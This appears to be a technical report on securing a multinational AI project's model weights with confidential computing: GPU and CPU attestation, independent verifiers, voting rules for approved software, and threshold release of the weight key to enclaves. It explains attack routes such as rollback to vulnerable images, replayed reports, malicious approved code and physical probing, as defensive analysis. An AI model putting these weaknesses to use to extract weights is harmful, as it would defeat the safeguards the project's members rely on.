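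The approved image solves this by checking the GPU. Its software opens the encrypted session with the GPU, verifies that this GPU signed the attestation report, and loads the weights only if it did. The CPU's report shows that this software is running, so the members can rely on its check. The software can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's report, using a field that both AMD and Intel let the virtual machine fill. The CPU's signature then covers both reports, and each member can inspect the GPU's report directly.

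A server with several GPUs must attest every GPU, because one in ordinary mode would expose whatever part of the model it holds. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the server's attestation report also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's general availability announcement.

### What a passing result leaves open

A passing result shows that, when the nonce arrived, a chip certified by NVIDIA was in confidential mode with known firmware, and that a genuine AMD or Intel CPU had started a virtual machine from a known image. A verifier in another country can learn this without entering the building that houses the machine.

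Attestation doesn't show that the software is harmless, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. If the approved image contains a hidden function that copies the weights to an outside address, or an honest mistake that exposes them, the server will still pass. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its technology doesn't protect against, including a malicious image, vulnerable code in the virtual machine and an application that logs what it processes. The software is also measured when it loads, so the hash doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw to take control of the running program.

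The reports also don't establish who owns the server or where it is. Intel's sample result includes the GPU's model, a unique device number, the firmware versions and whether debugging is off, but not the server's owner or location. The members could keep out machines they never bought by recording the device numbers at purchase and accepting only those. But an approved server would give the same result if its host moved it to a military base. Location matters a great deal to the members because it determines whose police and engineers can reach the machine.

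NVIDIA aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as a device that records the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but it does not promise to stop sophisticated ones. A GPU that somebody has opened and wired to a probe could sign the same report as an untouched one. NVIDIA also does not promise to prevent denial of service, such as cutting the server's power.

### What outsiders can see inside the GPU

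Gu and colleagues tested whether the H100 does what NVIDIA promises. They used a single H100 on a server with AMD CPUs, added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, and observed the closed-source software from outside.

Gu and colleagues identified several small processors on the GPU that share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and negotiates the session keys. A processor called SEC2 decrypts data arriving from the CPU, and separate copy engines encrypt data leaving the protected memory. This outline is partly guesswork. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the Foundation Security Processor sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation, but NVIDIA's patents assign those jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because users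 have to trust the part of the chip that contains both processors. Since the sources conflict, however, outsiders can't confirm which component signs the report.

Researchers tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB window through which a host normally controls the GPU, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 fields), and nearly all the rest returned zero. So the firewall works, but NVIDIA has not published what most of the GPU's registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain the ones that are still readable in confidential mode.

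They then traced six routes by which data moves between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. They decoded 1,588 types of command on the route for management commands. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command but leaves most of the information about it unencrypted, so a host can follow what the driver is doing. A host may also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by altering the pointers in the queue. On another route, the time taken by large transfers revealed something about their size.

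These leaks expose control information, not the weights. The most relevant one for a joint project affects memory wiping, where the signals that mark a step as complete are unprotected. Each lease ends with a wipe, and a forged signal might make an unfinished wipe look finished. The firmware also wipes memory at every reset, so a lease should end with a GPU reset as a second safeguard, not just a command to clear memory.

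The biggest unknown is the route through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Applications use it to put data on the GPU, so the weights would presumably go this way too. Its software is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not determine whether data on this route stays secret or intact. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. Several governments about to spend billions on NVIDIA's GPUs might get a confidential review of the code, and could reasonably make this a condition of the purchase.

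### Three generations compared

A large model doesn't fit into the 80 GB of memory on an H100, so a joint project would have to spread its model over several GPUs. The links between those GPUs matter as much as the link to the CPU.

Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, both encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU. Usually, the sender encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the host can read but that holds only encrypted data. The receiver then collects and decrypts the data. Blackwell also supports a newer method that encrypts the link directly, without a buffer, if the CPU and drivers support it.

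NVIDIA's 2023 white paper described encrypted transfers between Hopper GPUs over NVLink, its fast GPU-to-GPU connection. But in the eight-GPU mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, NVLink traffic is unencrypted because NVIDIA dropped the encryption for speed. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, the fully encrypted mode supports only one GPU per virtual machine, so a model too big for one Hopper GPU has to use the unencrypted links. Those links carry at least the model's intermediate results, and also its weights whenever the software copies them from one GPU to another.

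Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's drivers still supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that eight-GPU servers worked with full NVLink encryption, and NVIDIA now lists this for its B200 and B300 servers. Larger models would have to run across several servers. The 2025 release notes rule out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a GPU exchange data directly with the network, so traffic between servers would have to go through the protected virtual machine, where software can encrypt it.

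NVIDIA's documents are least clear about whether GPU memory is encrypted. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA doesn't encrypt it because it considers the package safe from common physical attack tools. For Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". This doesn't establish that Blackwell's GPU memory is encrypted, because NVIDIA's 2023 white paper has almost the same sentence about the H100 and says a few pages later that the H100's memory is unencrypted. The release notes claim encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package, but not for the B200. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, the members should assume that weights on a B200 sit unencrypted in memory inside the package. Gu and colleagues call probing such memory technically challenging, with a high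 chance of destroying the chip, but a host state could afford to ruin a few chips.

The next generation, Rubin, extends protection from a server to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA, a Vera Rubin rack forms one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. NVIDIA says that Rubin also protects GPU memory, but does not say that the memory is encrypted.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin rack |
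|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-GPU link | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| GPU-GPU links | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Inside the protected domain, 72 GPUs |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted | No clear statement; assume unencrypted | "Protected"; encryption not stated |
| CPU | AMD or Intel | AMD or Intel | NVIDIA Vera |

A comparison by NVIDIA shows that its earlier CPU, Grace, has no confidential computing, so the Blackwell racks built around Grace can't supply the CPU half of an attestation, but Vera can. With Vera Rubin, the members would have to trust one chip maker instead of two. This weakens security less than it may seem, because the two makers never checked each other's work, so a false report from either one is enough to expose the weights on a Hopper server.

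### Running a verifier without relying on NVIDIA's servers

A verifier for NVIDIA GPUs can use three online services run by NVIDIA. One publishes the reference values for drivers and firmware, and another gives the current status of certificates. The third, the Remote Attestation Service, performs the whole verification and issues a signed verdict. Intel's hosted service checks the CPU's report itself but forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA, and it issues no verdict if NVIDIA doesn't respond. AMD and Intel supply the certificates for their own CPUs.

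NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the hosted service in its title. This is sensible advice for a company that mainly distrusts its cloud provider, since NVIDIA will have the freshest data. But if the host state is also NVIDIA's home country, the other members have much less reason to trust a verdict from NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's white paper also describes a step where the service can apply rules that accept a known mismatch in the measurements. A member that uses the service should therefore check the individual results, such as whether the nonce and each measurement matched, as well as the overall verdict.

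A member state can run its own verifier. NVIDIA and Intel both offer ways to check reports locally, but these still need NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. The reference values are easier to handle because NVIDIA publishes them in signed files, so a member can download the ones it needs, check the signatures and keep the files indefinitely. Anyone can query NVIDIA's service for the list of files, which covers drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards.

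Certificate status is harder because it goes out of date. If a verifier accepts a week-old status, a chip that NVIDIA revoked six days ago still passes. If it requires a live answer, NVIDIA can stop every key release by not replying, and a government can do the same by ordering it not to reply. The members would have to agree on a maximum age for the status, and a few days seems a fair compromise. The verifier should also include a nonce in its status request, although NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists the nonce as optional. Without one, a host carrying the traffic could replay an answer from before the revocation.

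NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system for sites that are cut off from the internet or have strict rules about where data may go. The customer runs it on its own premises, under an agreement with NVIDIA, and it stores copies of the reference values and the certificate status. It might also give the members some privacy. NVIDIA's own service collects the internet address of whoever queries it, along with the GPU's unique identity, so NVIDIA could see which government was checking which server, and when.

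A member that runs its own verifier doesn't need NVIDIA's servers to make the decision, but it still relies on NVIDIA's signature. The member can build the virtual machine's image from source code and compute the expected hash itself, if the build gives the same result every time. It can't do this for the GPU's firmware, because the source is secret. It can check that the GPU runs exactly the firmware that NVIDIA published, and it can accept only one version, but it has to trust NVIDIA about what that version does.

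## Agreeing on the approved configuration and changing it

Attestation identifies the program a server is running but doesn't establish that the program is safe, so anyone who controls the list of approved programs effectively has another way to get the weights. If an engineer writes a short program that decrypts the weights and sends them to an outside address, and the program's fingerprint is on the approved list, all nine members' verifiers will accept the server running it. The members will then send their shares, and the engineer will get the weights without stealing any shares.

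Changing the list must therefore require at least as many members as releasing the key. In the example with nine founders, six must release their shares. If five could add a program to the list, and every verifier followed the list automatically, those five could approve the engineer's program and the other four would send it their shares without noticing, so the real threshold would be five. If a secretariat kept the list for everyone, whoever controlled its signing key would control the weights. Raising the list's threshold above six makes it harder to get bad code past members who follow the rules, but six members acting together could still rebuild the key without any enclave.

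### What the configuration has to fix

| Setting | What could happen if the members left it open |
|---|---|
| Chip models | The host could use GPUs that send data to each other unencrypted |
| Minimum firmware versions | The host could load genuine firmware with a known flaw |
| Virtual machine image | The host could run any program it liked |
| Fingerprint of the model files | The host could load an earlier version of the model, from before its safety training |
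| Who may send requests | The host could let anyone use the model |
| What may leave the machine | A program could send out the weights, or enough answers for someone to train an imitation |
| Logging | Users' requests, or parts of the enclave's memory, could end up on the host's disks |
| Debug modes off | The operator could look inside the running program |

The chips' reports cover the hardware, firmware, debug settings and image. The other settings are secure only if the image contains them or the CPU's report includes a hash of them. Otherwise, an operator could start the approved image with a settings file that turns on full logging. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the hash method. A policy file defines what a container, a packaged program, may do, and the file's hash has to match a field in the report that the AMD processor signs.

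In a joint project, the model's fingerprint has to cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers a model processes. Otherwise, someone could change the model's behaviour through the smaller files without touching the weights. NVIDIA covers all of these files when it signs the models in its own catalogue, using a manifest that lists a hash for each file.

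If the image contains the list of users who may send requests, adding one more ministry changes the fingerprint and requires a vote. The image could instead contain the public key of an office that signs user permits. Adding users would then be quicker, but the office could admit anyone without a vote.

### Building the same program nine times

The members can read a program's source code, but the server runs a compiled version that people can't easily read. To check that the two match, the members need a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time. Ordinary builds often differ slightly because the tools insert the time or a folder name. Once the developers remove such differences, Japan and Germany can each compile the agreed source on their own computers and compare their files' fingerprints with the one proposed for the list. If all three match, nobody altered the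 program between the source and the finished file. If Japan gets a different result, the members should postpone the vote until they know why.

OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, claims that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, according to Help Net Security. A full virtual machine image is larger and harder to reproduce. Matching fingerprints also don't rule out corrupted build tools, because if all nine members use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program.

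Reading the source has limits too. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues say that a user who trusts nobody would have to review and rebuild all the code, which is impossible in practice because reviewers miss critical flaws for years and cloud services often change weekly. Nine governments are better placed than an ordinary customer, since they can hire many reviewers and don't need new features every week. They will still miss flaws, and the best way to miss fewer is to leave everything the model doesn't need out of the image.

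The build copies NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA code into the image as a precompiled file, so all nine members can get the same fingerprint for an image that contains code none of them can read. A match therefore gives less assurance than it seems to, and the members should record which parts they compiled themselves.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect commercial security designs to fall short for treaties between states, because chip companies hurry products to market and build for less dangerous adversaries. They prefer open designs, such as the OpenTitan security chip, or a design that the states develop together. A published design can still contain a subtle backdoor. They mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. They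 propose that the designers justify every choice to the other states. No leading AI chip has an open design today, so a joint project would have to accept closed parts or wait.

### Security patches and old versions

Any change to the image changes its fingerprint, even a security fix. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the approved driver and NVIDIA releases a fix the next day. The members still have to build the new image, review it and vote. If that takes three weeks, they have to either run the vulnerable driver or do without the model in the meantime.

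Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues conclude that cloud users can't review every patch before it goes live, so they propose a public ledger. Users' software accepts a version of the code only if it appears in the ledger, and nobody can delete an entry, so an auditor can later trace bad code to whoever signed it. They give the example of a provider, possibly under pressure from a local authority, that presents malicious code as a legitimate security update. Members of a joint project have reason to fear the same from the host state. The ledger would deter a company that depends on its reputation, but if a state copies the weights, discovering this afterward doesn't recover them.

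If the members let an emergency panel of any three approve urgent patches, those three could also approve the engineer's program, and the threshold for getting the weights would drop from six to three.

A safer rule would require six members to add a version to the list but let any four remove one. Removing a version can stop the model, but it can't leak the weights. Any four members can already stop new releases by withholding their shares, so this rule gives them no new power. In the example, four members would delete the flawed version on Monday night, and the model would stay off until six had approved the fix. Deleting a version doesn't affect an enclave that already has the key, so the members would also have to end its lease. Reproducible builds help shorten the outage, because reviewers need to read only the lines of source that changed and can then rebuild the image to confirm that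 nothing else did.

Replacing a version across many servers takes time, and some servers would fail attestation mid-upgrade if verifiers accepted only one version. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), a guide from an industry association, recommends that verifiers accept both the old and new versions during the changeover. Operators then remove the old version from the accepted list if the new one works, or the new version if it fails. This overlap keeps the service running, but if the old version has a serious vulnerability, a host can keep using it until the overlap ends. For such patches, the joint project should skip the overlap and accept the interruption.

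In a rollback attack, a host keeps a copy of an old image that has a security vulnerability, starts it on a genuine chip and requests the key. The attestation accurately reports the old image, so if the members still approve that image, the host gets the key released and can use the vulnerability to read the weights. The members prevent this by removing the old image's fingerprint from the approved list, which makes their verifiers reject the report. For firmware, they can set a minimum version number instead of listing every bad version.

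The verifiers also need the current list. If six members forget to update theirs, the host can get six shares for the old image. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe two remedies. Approvals can expire unless somebody renews them regularly, or the ledger can issue a dated proof that an approval is still the latest. With a fresh proof every day, a host could use an outdated version for at most a day.

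### Testing the flexHEG rules on nine members

The most detailed options for changing shared rules come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules about the chip's use. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. The hardware doesn't exist yet, but the procedures for changing the rules could also govern a list of approved configurations.

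Aarne and Petrie start with *approver consensus*, in which every approver has to sign a change. They assume a small group of major states or blocs, because each approver gets a veto. With nine separate approvers, New Zealand alone could keep a security patch off the approved list. Consensus also lets the most risk-tolerant approver block new restrictions. If eight approvers wanted to stop the model answering questions about biological weapons and one refused, the old configuration would stay.

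Smaller states could share a vote, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. In the example, the United States could be one approver, its four intelligence partners a second, and the four states in the chip supply chain a third. If three of a group's four members had to agree before the group approved a change, each change would need the United States and three states from each group, seven in all. Two states in the same group could still block a patch.

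The main alternative is a *supermajority*, in which k of n votes are enough to approve a change. Blocking a change then takes n − k + 1 votes, which is four under a six-of-nine rule, because three opponents still leave six states in favour. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too low. They expect major states to insist on a veto of their own. The rule from the weighted key split, which requires the United States and any five others, can give the United States a veto here too.

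| Rule for adding code | Fewest states that can add code | Fewest states that can block a patch |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | 1 |
| Three blocs | 7 | 1 (the United States) or 2 in one bloc |
| Six of nine | 6 | 4 |
| The United States and five others | 6 | 1 (the United States) or 4 others |
| Any three, as a fast track | 3 | 7 |

A supermajority can also abuse its power without touching the weights. Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority could slow down the chips that one state mainly uses. Similarly, six members of a joint project could approve a configuration that rejects every request from the other three. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that limit future rules, but doubt that anyone could define fairness precisely enough for a machine to enforce. A narrower rule, such as requiring every configuration to accept requests from all nine members, would be easier to check. Six colluding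 members could still ignore it, but the other three would notice.

Under *expiring updates*, each approved version lapses after a fixed period, for example three months, and the device locks if nobody has installed a new one. This suits the joint project because forgotten versions drop off the list automatically. Aarne and Petrie suggest periods of about a month at first, while bugs are still common, and longer ones later.

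A failed negotiation could shut the system down. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else. In the joint project, a host that had already copied the weights would be in this position. It would lose little from a shutdown, but the other members would lose their only access to the model.

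Aarne and Petrie propose an *extension during disagreement*, which would let some fraction of the approvers extend approval of the current version. If all nine members must agree, this is essential, because otherwise one state could stop the model by letting the approval lapse. Under a six-of-nine rule it adds very little, because six members who want to continue can renew the approval themselves, and if only five do, the key release fails anyway for lack of shares.

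Extensions can also weaken security. Members might agree on a stricter version while a few of them secretly extend the old one for their own data centres, and a device that only checks signatures would accept the old version because it can't detect the new one. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, making chips report their version, or building signing devices that can't approve two conflicting versions, though such signing devices still need research. Members that run their own verifiers are less exposed, since each knows what it has voted for. Still, nobody should be able to extend a version that four members have deleted as unsafe.

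A *baseline ruleset* is a restrictive set of rules that takes over when the current one expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, since nobody can take away the uses it permits. They consider it very hard to build into early flexHEGs. A baseline would be simpler here because it is another entry on the list. All nine members could agree in advance on a configuration that lets each government send a limited number of requests and forbids retraining.

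The baseline needs maintenance, however. If its code never changed, known vulnerabilities would accumulate, and a host could always roll back to it. The members could keep what the baseline permits unchanged, but they would have to keep patching its software and vote on each patch. They would also still have to send their shares, so four members could stop the baseline too by withholding theirs, unless they had agreed to leave their verifiers running.

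The simplest combination is probably best for the nine founders: the same rule for adding code as for using the key, deletion by any four members, and approvals that expire after a few months. They could add a baseline once the ordinary procedure works.

### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

Microsoft's open-source Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) lets a group vote on which code may run in enclaves. Microsoft's *Confidential Consortium Framework* presents it as a way for several parties to compute on confidential data without trusting each other or a privileged operator. A CCF service runs on several servers, called nodes, each with its own enclave.

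Its voting rules are in a program called the constitution. According to Microsoft's *Governance*, one function checks that a proposal is well formed, a second counts the ballots and decides whether it passes, and a third carries it out. If four equal members decide by strict majority, a proposal needs three votes. Another sample constitution gives every member a veto. The nine founders could write "the United States and five others" into the second function in a few lines. Members can amend the constitution under its own rules, so amendments need the same threshold as code changes. Otherwise, a smaller group could lower the threshold and then approve whatever it liked.

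On AMD processors, the members can vote on the image's fingerprint and on the hash of the container's policy. They can also approve an issuer whose signature makes a virtual machine acceptable. This requires fewer votes, but whoever holds the issuer's signing key can change the virtual machine without a new vote, so states should list individual fingerprints instead. The members also set minimum firmware versions for each CPU model, as Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* explains.

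A new node trying to join a running network stays "pending" until the members vote to trust that particular node, even if it runs approved code, according to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*. This second check is useful for a joint project, because a host couldn't add an unknown server just by loading the right image.

Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* describes upgrading a service with three nodes. The members register the fingerprint of the new code, add three new nodes and vote to trust them. The operators then retire the old nodes one by one, and the members finally remove the old fingerprint. The service can't accept changes for a few seconds while a new node takes over as leader. Removing the old fingerprint protects against rollback, but the guide leaves it until the upgrade has succeeded. A project fixing a serious vulnerability would remove it first.

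CCF's documentation also supports the argument that approving code amounts to having a key. A group can make the operator a member with special powers to add nodes and update the code, but the constitution forbids the operator to add members or recover the service after a failure. Microsoft warns that the operator could get around these limits with a code update. If the operator isn't a member, this risk disappears, but then the operator can't install urgent patches itself.

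CCF keeps a plain-text record of governance decisions, and Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework* encourages customers to download the record and check its integrity. The nine founders could use such a service to hold their votes and their list, but they would have to add the GPU's reference values, since CCF's votes concern the CPU's enclave. CCF itself also relies on enclaves, so a flaw in the chips could compromise both the list and the model's protection at once. Each member should keep its own copy of the list and compare it with the shared one before sending a share.

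### Writing the list down

The nine verifiers will probably be different programs, so the members need a format that every verifier interprets the same way. The IETF has been developing one for reference values, called CoRIM. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft for AMD's enclaves, is "not meant to encode complex policy decisions". It can record the expected fingerprint, but the members have to record a rule such as "accept the old version until Friday" separately.

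Chip makers also decide what goes into the files they publish. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, which covers network cards, includes only the measurements that affect the card's security. This makes the files shorter, but NVIDIA decides which measurements matter.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) comes closer to what a joint project needs, because it combines the expected values with the conditions for decrypting the weights. The model's builder signs those conditions and can withdraw access later if they change. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that "WCM protects the model from the customer," the reverse of how he sees ordinary confidential computing.

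The standard comes with 91 tests, but Help Net Security points out that they check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. A verifier could therefore pass all 91 and still accept a fake GPU report. The members would have to write their own tests for real hardware to confirm that all nine verifiers reject unacceptable reports, such as those showing an old firmware version or debug mode switched on.

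The manifest is also designed for a single builder, but in a joint project the conditions belong to nine governments. They could split a signing key like the decryption key, so that any six members together produce one ordinary signature. The existing software might then need little change, but such a signature doesn't normally show which six took part. Alternatively, each member could sign separately, with six signatures being enough. This would take up slightly more space but would record which governments approved the code.

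## Releasing the key, step by step

Once the members have signed the list of approved configurations, a server in the host state can ask them for the weight key. In the nine-member example, any six shares recover that key. The host's staff carry every message between the server and the members, so the protocol has to work even if those staff read, delay, replace or replay the messages.

Before any server starts, the members vote on a permit. It lists the model version, the approved configuration, the device numbers of the servers that may run the model, and an end date. Each member loads the permit into its own verifier, which can then handle requests without an official approving each one.

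### The protocol for nine members

1. The operator starts the approved image on a permitted server. The software in the enclave generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. If the image came with a ready-made key pair, anyone with a copy of the image could read the private key and open the shares.

2. Each member sends a nonce. The enclave hashes the nine nonces into one number and passes it to the GPUs, so one set of reports answers all nine members. Without nonces, the host could send a report it had saved earlier. That report contains an old public key, so the trick works only if the host has the matching private key, which it might have got by destroying one server to reach its memory. It could then use that one dead server to collect the key to every later model.

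3. The enclave checks the GPUs' reports. It then hashes its public key, the nonces and those reports together, and puts the result in the field of the CPU's report that software can fill. The CPU signs the report. If the signature didn't cover the public key, the host could forward a genuine report with its own public key attached, and the members would encrypt their shares to the host.

4. Each member's own verifier checks the signatures, the measurements, the device numbers and its own nonce. If all nine relied on a common verifier, anyone who controlled it could get every share with one false verdict.

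5. Each member that consents encrypts its share to the enclave's public key and signs the message. If the members sent their shares unencrypted, the host's staff could collect six from the network cable. Without the signatures, the host could slip in shares of its own.

6. The enclave compares each share with a fingerprint that the members recorded when they split the key, and then combines six shares. If it skipped the comparison, one false share would spoil the result and nobody would know who had sent it. With the comparison, the enclave can name the sender and use a seventh member's share instead.

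7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and checks them against the fingerprint in the permit. Otherwise, the host could give it an altered file.

8. The enclave erases the shares and the weight key, and keeps only the weights, which the model needs to run. If the key stayed in memory, an intruder who could read just 32 bytes would be able to open the encrypted file, which the host already has. Without the key, the intruder would have to copy hundreds of gigabytes out of the enclave.

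9. Each member that sent a share sends the other eight a signed record of it, over a connection that the host doesn't run. Without these records, six members could run the model and the other three might not find out.

The host could also record the encrypted shares and decrypt them later with a quantum computer if the members used elliptic-curve encryption, as many systems do. The members can already use ML-KEM for this step instead, because each one sends an ordinary encrypted message to a single recipient, which requires no threshold decryption.

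### One broker or nine verifiers

The flow that chip makers recommend is similar but ends differently. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner encrypts the model, writes a key-release policy, and uploads the key and the policy to a key management system on the customer's premises. The operator starts the protected virtual machine. A verifier issues a nonce, software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, and the verifier compares that evidence with the reference values. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and disabled security features. The Key Broker Service then confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, and releases the key.

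The nine members' verifiers carry out nearly the same checks. But the broker has the whole key and decides alone, so whoever controls the broker can rewrite the policy to accept a different image, or copy the key. In a joint project the broker would be in the host state, where a court could order its operator to do either.

Splitting the key among nine members doesn't help if they send their shares whenever the broker reports a successful attestation. A thief would then need to corrupt only the broker, so the real threshold would be one. For a real threshold of six, six members must each evaluate the evidence and decide separately whether to release their shares.

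In a working system on the NEAR blockchain, the computers that share the master secret don't check attestations themselves. NEAR One (2026), which develops the network's software, describes a service that gives each application in an enclave a secret key for encrypting its storage. The computers, called nodes, keep the master secret safe as long as fewer than t of them are malicious. The application's developer publishes a program on the blockchain that checks attestations, and the nodes produce the key for whatever that program accepts, even if it wrongly accepts an ordinary server. This is tolerable when the developer owns the application, since each application has its own key and a careless developer harms only its own users, but no single member of a joint project owns the model in that way.

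The project can still use a broker to collect the evidence from a server, send a copy to each member and carry the encrypted shares back. A dishonest broker could lose or delay messages, but the host can already do that.

### Existing systems with shared key release

EigenAI comes closest to the protocol above. In the design by Alves and colleagues, each key-share holder checks the attestation independently. The enclave and the key server then attest to each other, so the enclave can also verify that the key server is genuine. The system replaces its keys periodically, and the key servers do not rebuild retired ones. A joint project could retire old model versions in the same way, with its members refusing to send key shares for them even to a server that passes every check.

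EigenAI's designers describe the threshold only as t-of-n, without numbers. EigenCompute, a related product from the same company that runs customers' programs in enclaves, doesn't have a threshold yet. According to EigenCloud, its developer EigenLabs operates the only key server for all of these programs during the alpha phase. The planned threshold version should tolerate the failure of up to a third of the operators. Until then, customers have to trust EigenLabs as well as Intel's hardware and Google's attestation service, according to EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model*.

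Google put a split key into service in Privacy Sandbox, a set of advertising tools. Browsers sent encrypted reports about ads and purchases to advertising companies, which added them up inside an enclave without being able to read any single report. According to Accenture, a consulting firm, it and Google acted as "coordinators", each holding part of the decryption key and releasing it only to an enclave running an approved version of the code. This amounts to a 2-of-2 threshold, so neither could decrypt the reports alone and either could stop the system. Accenture began operating its half on 25 September 2023, for enclaves on Amazon's cloud.

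Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. The firm found no flaws in the design, according to Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service*. The two coordinators, Google and Accenture, were less independent than two governments would be, because Google selected and paid Accenture and both ran the same open-source software.

In October 2025, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire most of the tools because few companies had adopted them. Turner (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, wrote that the enclaves would stop producing summary reports by late December 2025. Neither announcement mentions a problem with the shared key.

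Microsoft and the British chip maker Graphcore developed the only one of these systems built for training a model. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a "trusted mode" for Graphcore's AI chip that lets several parties who don't trust each other train a model together. A security processor on the board generates a fresh public key, which the attestation covers. Each party checks the attestation, then sends its data keys and a secret random number, all encrypted to that processor.

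The processor runs all the parties' random numbers through a function that produces two keys. One encrypts the checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved in case of a crash, and the other encrypts the finished model. Even if eight of nine parties pooled their numbers, they couldn't work out either key. To resume from a checkpoint, all the parties have to supply their old numbers and new ones for the next stretch of training.

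This is a 9-of-9 rule, so if one party loses its number or refuses to provide it, nobody can read the checkpoints. The finished model is lost too, unless the parties agreed beforehand on someone to receive its key. The prototype was far from a usable product. It ran on a single chip on a development board, and Vaswani and colleagues had not yet implemented secure resumption from a checkpoint. Like NEAR's service, the prototype protects its messages with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a joint project would have to replace.

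| System | Who has to agree | What the key protects | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | t of n key servers | Users' requests and answers | Published design; related product uses one key server |
| Privacy Sandbox | Both coordinators | Advertising reports | Ran from 2023; Google has retired it |
| Graphcore's trusted mode | Every party | Checkpoints and the finished model | Prototype on one chip |
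| NEAR's key service | t of n nodes, after one program checks the attestation | Applications' storage | Feature of the NEAR network |

### Hundreds of servers

The protocol covers one server, but a joint project might run 300. The quickest way to start them all would be for the members to release the key to one lead enclave, which would check the other 299 and pass the key on. But that enclave would be a single broker in the host's building, and if the host broke into it, the host could send the key to any machine.

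It is safer for every server to go through the full protocol. After a power cut, 300 servers would each need nine verifications. If each verification took a second, a verifier checking the 300 servers one at a time would need five minutes, and reloading the weights might well take longer. The members can also sign the public keys of the servers they approve. A large model that runs across several servers needs these signatures, because each server must know that the machine it sends data to is also an approved enclave.

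An enclave loses the contents of its memory, including its private key, when it restarts, so a restarted server has to repeat the protocol. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, measured about 18 seconds to start a protected virtual machine, which they consider too slow for cloud services that start new AI agents on demand. They speed up attestation by reusing old measurements of the parts that haven't changed. A joint project rarely restarts its servers, so it can run the full check each time.

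If the operator reports that server 212 has failed, the members can't tell whether its power supply is faulty or the host's engineers have taken it to a laboratory. They should remove its device number from the permit until an inspector has examined the server.

A replacement device has a new device number, which needs the members' approval even if the attestation is perfect. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers in 2025 used a forged attestation to join the test network of a blockchain, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that its machines share. The researchers recommended that such networks require permission in addition to attestation. A list of approved device numbers prevents anyone from using a key taken from one of the very many chips not on the list, though it doesn't stop a host from extracting the signing key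 of a listed chip. The members could approve a batch of spare servers in advance, so that a routine replacement doesn't have to wait for a vote.

### Training and new weights

A long training run has to save checkpoints on the host's disks, so the enclaves must encrypt each one before it leaves protected memory. The members could adapt Graphcore's method so that losing one member doesn't destroy the model. At the start of the run, one enclave generates a checkpoint key, mixing in a secret random number from each member in case its own random numbers are weak. It splits the key 6-of-9, encrypts each member's share to that member, and sends the whole key to the other training servers over their encrypted links. When the run ends, the enclaves do the same with a new key for the finished weights.

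The enclave should erase its readable copy only after enough members confirm that their shares have arrived and work. Erasing it after six confirmations would mean that the loss of one share destroys the model, while waiting for all nine would let one member hold up the project. Eight seems reasonable, with the enclave storing the ninth share in encrypted form until its owner collects it.

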